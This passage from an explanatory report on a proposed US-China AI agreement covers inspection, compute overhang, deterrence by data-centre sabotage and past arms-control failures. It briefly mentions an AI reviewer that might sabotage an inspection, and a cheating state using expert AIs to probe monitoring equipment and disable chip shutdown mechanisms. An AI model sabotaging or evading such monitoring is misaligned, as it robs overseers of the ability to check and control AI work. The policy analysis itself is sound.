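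However, many ideas that work in small tests fail in large models, so a secret team would eventually want to try its discoveries on more chips. Inspectors could review the training code used on monitored clusters for undeclared methods. They wouldn't find the small experiments, but they could stop the team from using the world's largest data centres to exploit the results. The team could still use any chips it had hidden, so the value of these reviews depends on how well inspectors can find hidden chips.

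Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify compliance and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective against covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards and add asylum for a whistleblower's family, which a Chinese engineer might value more than the money. At declared companies, AI tools could read code and experiment records and alert inspectors only to possible violations.

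Making the research illegal would also discourage it. Scher guesses that the total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The ban would do least to deter a government's own project, since that government's police would not enforce it there.

Secret data centres are the hardest problem on Scher's list, and automated research makes the problem harder. Today a covert project needs both chips and rare experts, who could reveal it. Once AI can do most of the research, the project will need only chips and a good model. Plan A expresses hope that better lie detectors will eventually help governments rule out covert projects. Scher would also fund research on lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not established that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening.

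### Whole-lab inspection

The commentary in AI Frontiers argues that governments needn't wait for any of this technology. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access, could question employees, and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also use AI to search these records. The proposal is modelled on nuclear arms control, under which American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand.

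Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that they couldn't enforce with a network tap. They could examine the jobs that use the most compute, limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, and stop AI from starting training runs by itself. They could also measure how much post-training had improved a model and block its release if the gain was too large. Much of the evidence exists because many companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

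Inspectors would have a huge amount of material to read, since Anthropic's own search for break-ins covered hundreds of millions of records. They would have to rely on AI to read most of it, and Scher warns that a reviewing AI might be incompetent or open to manipulation, or might even sabotage the inspection. Whole-lab inspection also covers only the laboratories that inspectors know about, so a search for hidden chips would still be necessary.

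Most companies would first object that verification could expose their trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that they are already losing them. Employees change jobs and publish papers, foreign governments can bribe or threaten insiders, and hackers can get in through software or hardware suppliers. It argues that a rival would therefore soon catch up with any country that raced ahead. China's short lag behind the United States and the weak security of American laboratories support part of this argument.

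But analysts expect the restrictions of November 2026 to widen the American lead, which they would hardly do if secrets flowed as freely as this argument suggests. A thief gets fragments and may not know whether they are current. An inspector who could read the code and logs, and ask the engineers to explain them, would learn how the whole system fits together, including which approaches had failed. Anthropic redacted METR's November study to keep such details from competitors. The United States would also give away more than China, because it is ahead.

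How much the loss of secrets matters depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their algorithms and training methods anyway, so inspectors would learn little that was not already public. Under a full halt, neither country could legally use the other's secrets to build a better model, though both would still know them if the halt ended. The loss would matter most under a mild pacing deal, in which companies went on competing while a rival's inspectors read their notes. Governments considering such a deal have good reason to wait for tools that protect secrets, or to start by giving inspectors narrower access.

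### Would monitoring expose private life to governments?

Many critics of Plan A called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander answers that the rules apply to factories, large buyers and data centres, and compares them with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Those controls require makers and sellers to register, keep records and admit inspectors, but most people never notice them. He estimates that the chip industry now has about an average regulatory burden and would become more heavily regulated than 95% of American industries.

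The system would not cover phones and laptops at first. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, far more than a phone or laptop. Training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, according to the plan's estimate, which is too many to use in secret. If production of these devices approached twice today's level, governments might cap it or require chips that can't train AI.

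This defence is convincing for tracking chips but less so for inference, where the data are people's questions and the AI's answers. Alexander points out that companies already review conversations. OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada, and the company decided not to. Plan A would have consumer AI services keep no data. According to the summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, data centres serving customers would remain private, while those training frontier models would publish what they do.

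Those promises conflict with other parts of the plan. It relies on inference monitoring to stop a covert project from using legal, expert-level AIs for its research, which requires a person or program to examine the requests. Scher describes automatic filters that would read prompts and answers, and thinks they would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster. The audit by fingerprint also requires companies to keep the original data until inspectors can no longer ask for it, so inspectors could not re-run the computations of a service that stored nothing.

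A treaty could reduce the conflict without removing it. Companies could keep conversations for a short period, during which inspectors could request a sample, and then delete them. The checking facility could report only whether an approved model had produced the answer, so governments would receive a count of violations but no conversations. But a filter that detects AI research can be changed to detect dissent, and Scher lists political repression among the main dangers of these mechanisms. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The approval requirement is especially important because Plan A would eventually let either government halt the chips remotely.

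The objection is therefore strongest against agreements that try to control what people use AI for. A limit on training alone would require knowing far less about people's conversations, but it would also restrict automated research less.

### Who decides what the evidence means?

The evidence inspectors find will usually be ambiguous, such as a power reading that is slightly too high or a few hundred chips missing from a warehouse. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that the plan's weakest point is deciding whether such an anomaly is an accounting error or part of a covert project. In several of Plan A's own failure scenarios, the monitoring works but officials explain the warning away.

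Even honest officials would struggle to tell real violations from false alarms. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 data centres every month, one of which is cheating. Their test catches a cheating site 90% of the time and wrongly flags an honest one 1% of the time. Each month they would get about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A government that treated every alarm as a betrayal would wreck the agreement, but if it got used to dismissing alarms, it could miss the real violation.

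A follow-up visit could settle many of these cases if governments were willing to demand one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member can't refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this right.

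## What happens if a pause ends or an agreement breaks?

A government might leave an AI agreement because it caught its rival cheating or because it changed its mind. The limits would end, but the chips, factories and research accumulated under them would remain, so the race that followed could be faster and more dangerous than the one the agreement interrupted. Some proposals try to prevent this by limiting this buildup, and others by letting each side destroy or sabotage the other's projects.

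### The overhang argument of 2023

A compute overhang is computing power that builds up during a pause and could abruptly speed up later progress. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) used the idea to argue against a moratorium. Belrose expected any realistic pause to exempt chip research, because chips have so many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Existing models would benefit somewhat during the pause, since cheaper computing lets a model try out many ideas and check its own work. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use the whole gain for training.

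*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to sudden jumps of this kind. When each model is only slightly better than the last, researchers can find its faults and use it to help check the next one. After a jump, they might not get a second chance. Governments could lift a pause gradually, but Belrose doubted they would manage a careful timetable. Even then, developers would get new computing power faster than they would have without a pause.

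*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) found no precedents. This is only mildly reassuring, because few technologies depend as heavily as AI does on an input that keeps getting cheaper by itself. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* cited the chip shortage at the time as strong evidence that a pause would not remove nearly all the obstacles to superintelligence. A reader of that essay drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that if three new generations of chips arrived during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power at the end. Belrose's rate gives only about 2.3 times as much over three years, so the size of the overhang depends greatly on how one measures progress in chips.

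Both calculations also assume that chips would improve as usual during a pause. But AI developers' chip orders fund much of that improvement, and a pause would probably reduce those orders.

During a six-week delay like Anthropic's, computing power per dollar would grow by about 3% at Belrose's rate and 17% at the reader's, so the argument is a poor objection to the delays companies tried in 2026. Over a one-year pause, it would grow by about 32% at Belrose's rate but fourfold at the reader's. If the pause lasted ten years and did not limit chips, the objection would be serious at either rate.

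### How large would the overhang be in *AI 2040*?

Plan A, the US–China deal in *AI 2040*, holds back better algorithms for years while the number of chips grows enormously. In July 2026, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compared this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

Under the plan, the world's computing power grows about fivefold (10^0.7) each year from 2030 to 2033, for a total increase of 10^2.1, which Forethought rounds to 100. Another year at the same rate and six slower ones, at about 10^0.2 a year, multiply it by 10^1.9, or roughly another 100. By 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much computing power as in 2030. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would therefore run 5² = 25 times as fast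 as in 2030, and in 2040 it would run 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, which Forethought gives as about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

Chips matter this much because AI systems that do research need them for both thinking and experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models an intelligence explosion in which the computing power for experiments stays constant. A project with 100 times as many chips could run many more AI researchers and many more experiments.

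The result depends most on the fivefold rule, which has to stay true through four successive tenfold increases. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast implies a factor of only 3.25 for each tenfold increase, though he made it for a much smaller difference in compute. Even a modest change in this factor has a large effect by 2040:

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | Speed-up by 2033 | Speed-up by 2040 | Time needed in 2040 for a one-year explosion |
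|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 23 days |
| 3.25 (from Parrack's estimate) | 11 | 112 | 3 days |
| 5 (AI Futures Project) | 25 | 625 | 14 hours |

Some research also can't go faster, however many chips a project has. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that if an experiment takes a week to show a result, the researchers have to wait a week. To fit a year's progress into a day, a project would have to get around almost every such delay at once, without time to test whether its shortcuts worked. This is a good reason to distrust the figure for 2040, but it is less of a problem for the 2033 figure. Even an explosion that took a month would leave governments very little time.

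The calculation also uses the whole world's computing power, which no single country would control. In Plan A, the American share falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, so America's computing power would grow about 4,400-fold. The fivefold rule would then give a speed-up of about 350-fold. China's share rises from 8% to 20%, so its computing power would grow 25,000-fold, for a speed-up of nearly 1,200-fold. Each speed-up is relative to the country's own position before the deal and assumes that a project could take over all the country's chips.

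Published research adds to the overhang. Under Plan A, companies must publish new algorithms even when governments forbid their use, as happens with continual learning in 2031. A country that broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods at once. As chips spread, more companies and countries would also be able to start an intelligence explosion. Forethought fears that if a government suspected one of them of planning to do so, it would be tempted to start one first.

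How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought gives two examples. If an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster could add little to the danger. But if the chance of extinction was 10%, because a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the deal could create the danger it was meant to avoid.

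*Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is the main cause of risk. Its author expects the outcome to depend on how much researchers know about alignment when the intelligence explosion starts, and they would learn more during each year of the deal. It adds that the people and AIs involved might choose to go more slowly than their chips allowed. Both points are reasonable, but a government that had just watched a treaty collapse would be under great pressure to hurry.

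### Freezing the hardware instead

Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments would ban new chip factories and additional computing power but let AI improve slowly through better software. Much less potential for rapid progress would build up, so a breakdown would be less dangerous and governments would find it easier to stop again later.

The drawback is that AI progress is probably safer when it comes from more chips than from better software. Developers with plenty of computing power can use very large models that reason in readable text, but a fixed supply would give them more reason to use smaller models that reason in strings of numbers, which people can't follow. Better software would also leak to covert projects more easily than chips would. Forethought suggests favouring methods that work only on a very large scale, and designing software and chips together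 so that a stolen program runs badly on anyone else's machines.

Forethought isn't sure which plan is safer, but thinks governments should start with the one that is easier to reverse. If they stopped building chips and then found that they couldn't trust the new software, they could build more data centres, though that would take time. If they built the chips and inspection then failed, they would have to destroy expensive data centres and factories.

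This is a good argument about chips, but software is hard to reverse too, since nobody can destroy a published algorithm. A reader of Forethought's essay considered the hardware freeze meaningfully worse than Plan A because software progress is harder to predict and someone might discover a new kind of AI that learns continually from little data. Governments would also have to agree on which research to allow, a problem critics found in Plan A too.

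Another reader favoured limiting chips but doubted that an explosion was near. This reader thought current models learn difficult new skills too slowly to set one off, but that the profits from them pay for a huge stock of chips. Nobody could predict when somebody might find a better method, and those chips would make it far more dangerous than it would have been ten years earlier. A government could therefore have reason to limit chips even if it didn't believe the AI Futures Project's timetable.

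### Two ways to deter a breakout

The AI Futures Project knew about the overhang and included a threat to deter anyone from exploiting it. Under *mutually assured compute destruction*, each country agrees to make its AI industry easy for the other to destroy. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted permission from the other country. If China finds that the United States has broken the deal, it withholds permission and destroys the American data centres, and the United States can do the same to China. Robots and chip factories go into zones that the other side can also destroy. Each country stores some chips out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it had before the deal.

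*Mutual assured AI malfunction* is a form of deterrence that requires no treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argued that a state that feared for its survival would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, by secretly spoiling its training runs or, if necessary, physically attacking its data centres, so no power would dare to try. They thought the world was already approaching this situation, and that governments could make it more stable by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happened inside them.

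*Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* calls the treaty scheme a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). But under the treaty, countries decide together what counts as a breach, while without a treaty each government decides for itself when a rival has gone too far. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered MAIM "highly not crazy" if its assumptions held. Under either scheme, a government would have to notice the breakout, act in time and be willing to accept the consequences.

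### Would anyone notice in time?

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to recognise. The United States and Russia can each detect one by radar, and each knows that the other can. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks readers to imagine that the only warning of a launch came from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. The threat to retaliate would then be much less convincing. An intelligence explosion may give no clearer signal than such a panel would.

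With a treaty, inspectors would already be working in declared data centres. But Forethought worries that a cheating government could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. It proposes that AIs everywhere refuse such work, though people trying to improve the equipment also need to study its weaknesses. Without a treaty, governments would depend mainly on spies and satellites, and might miss a real breakout or attack an ordinary company by mistake.

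Ambiguous evidence also makes the threat easier to abuse. The critic suggests that if China's economy came to depend less on chips than America's, Beijing might gain by declaring an emergency that caused both countries to lose their data centres. China might also fear that an unstable American president would declare one on a whim.

### Could a government act fast enough?

If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, a government that needed five days to confirm its suspicions would lose about a third of that time. Forethought describes how a cheating country might use such a delay. It would compromise the monitoring system, start the explosion in secret, and keep copying its weights and discoveries to somewhere safe. Meanwhile, it would disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, prepare troops to defend its data centres, and get ready to attack its rival's. By the time the rival destroyed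 its data centres, the cheating country would have what it needed to win the race to rebuild.

Forethought would therefore bar each country from keeping armed forces near its own data centres. More participants make the scheme harder to run. If Europe reached the frontier, some of its data centres might be within America's reach and the rest within China's. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones within its reach, and China and Europe could cheat together.

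Much of this hurry comes from the overhang that Plan A creates. If an explosion began with the computing power of 2030 and lasted a year, a saboteur would have months to act. But sabotage may only cause a delay. Around 2009 and 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept enriching. An AI company with backups could likewise recover from a sabotaged training run, and would then guard the next one better.

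### Would it carry out the threat?

Forethought considers the most serious weakness of the treaty scheme to be that fear of retaliation would protect a country that cheated. Fear of a Russian counterstrike deters the United States from launching nuclear missiles at Russia. Similarly, if the United States broke the treaty, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's.

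If the United States secretly started an intelligence explosion, China could race to catch up, leaving both countries' data centres intact, or carry out its threat to attack data centres, in which case both countries would lose theirs. These losses would be immediate and certain, while the danger from AI might still be disputed. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia has already persuaded Washington to relax controls on its chips, and Forethought expects the pressure against destroying whole industries to be far greater.

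China would also weaken its position in the race. Before the destruction, it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States. Afterwards, both countries would have only their stored chips, and China would have a tenth as many. It would have reason to act only if its leaders were still convinced that a fast intelligence explosion threatened everyone. Leaders and public opinion change, and a few days of hesitation could decide the outcome.

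*Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the danger of quick rebuilding would be small when the deal began and grow over time. The threat to destroy factories would then be most credible in the early years, when governments had fewer to destroy, and least credible when the overhang was largest.

Forethought suggests that governments could eventually let highly reliable AI systems decide whether to bomb the data centres, without human approval. This would end the hesitation, but a false alarm would wreck two economies. If such a system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be nearly 10%. Governments would also be giving AI the kind of power the deal is meant to keep under human control.

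The countries hosting the data centres might object. Friedman argues that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient territory instead of sovereign states, and that making infrastructure vulnerable doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. One critic quoted in *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put there because Canada is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz considers this a relatively minor problem if the deal pays well enough.

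Sabotage might be easier for a government to carry out without a treaty, because it could start with something small and deniable. The government might also have a strong motive. On a Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks gave the example of a superintelligence that designs a very good missile defence. A country with that defence could attack without fearing nuclear retaliation, so a rival might prefer to act first. Fearon doubts that AI could take away a prepared country's deterrent, which weakens the motive for sabotage, but leaders might not share his doubts.

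States have rarely risked attacking a major power's nuclear programme. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme, which had not yet produced a bomb. President Johnson decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons now, so an open attack on either country's data centres would be far more dangerous than any of these cases. Covert sabotage is more plausible, but it is less likely to stop a determined government.

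### How arms-control agreements have ended

If threats can't be relied on to hold an AI agreement together, its members need to know how such agreements usually fail. Five treaties and deals on nuclear and biological weapons ended, or broke down, in different ways:

| Agreement | What held | What broke | How it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | The treaty, which is still in force | Soviet compliance, from the start | Secret cheating |
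| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | The destruction of 2,692 missiles | Russian compliance, according to the United States | Alleged cheating, then open US withdrawal |
| START I, 1994–2009 | Arms cuts and inspections | Nothing major | Expiry on schedule |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Arms limits, with no large breach reported | Inspections and exchanges of data | Open Russian suspension, then expiry |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2016–2018 | Iran's limits, until 2019 | US relief from sanctions, then Iran's limits | Open US withdrawal |

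The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to expand its weapons programme in secret. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The convention has no inspection system. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and the US government suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

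Moscow's cheating is the most worrying precedent for a ban on AI research, because a very large programme stayed mostly hidden for more than 15 years. Other countries could tolerate the cheating because it didn't give Moscow a decisive advantage, but a hidden AI project might give its owner one.

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and it had strict inspections. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed all 2,692 of these missiles. Inspectors watched the work, visited bases at short notice and stayed permanently outside one missile factory in each country. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

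In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, five years after the accusation and six months after giving notice. It also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. Washington could wait that long because one new type of missile didn't quickly change the balance of power. AI could advance so much in five years that a government that waited as long to leave a broken AI agreement might have nothing left to protect.

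Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons. The first treaty expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect 14 months later. Inspections stopped in between, but neither country used the gap to build up its forces. That is encouraging, but new missiles take years to build, while in *AI 2040* the chips needed to resume AI development would already exist.

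Inspectors made 328 visits under the New START nuclear treaty before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022. In February 2023 it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to the treaty's limits. The United States reported no large breach, but without inspections it became less certain that Russia was complying. The treaty expired in February 2026. The inspections ended over a dispute that had little to do with the weapons they covered, and an AI agreement could similarly break down over Taiwan even if both sides were keeping to its terms.

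The nuclear deal with Iran failed even though inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran had given up most of its enriched uranium, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and admitted inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, objecting that some limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step.

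Before the nuclear deal, Iran would have needed an estimated two to three months to produce enough material for one bomb. When the United States left the deal, Iran would have needed about 12 months. By February 2023 that had fallen to 12 days, by the Pentagon's estimate, because Iran had installed better centrifuges and built up a stock of highly enriched uranium. An AI agreement could end with a similar acceleration, but Iran spent years building most of what it needed after the deal broke down. Under Plan A, the members would already have built what they needed, with everyone's permission, before the agreement ended.

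In these five cases, governments cheated where there were no inspections or after inspections had ended, but usually left or suspended the agreement openly while inspectors were at work. That is too few cases to establish a rule, but they suggest that a well-inspected AI agreement is more likely to end with an announcement than with a secret project. Even an announcement can lead to a dispute. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate. He also assumes that members of an AI agreement couldn't switch off each other's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

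The four months' notice Finke recommends would warn the other members. But with the overhang Forethought expects in 2033, an intelligence explosion would take only about two weeks, so the notice would protect them only if inspectors stayed in the data centres until the notice period ended.
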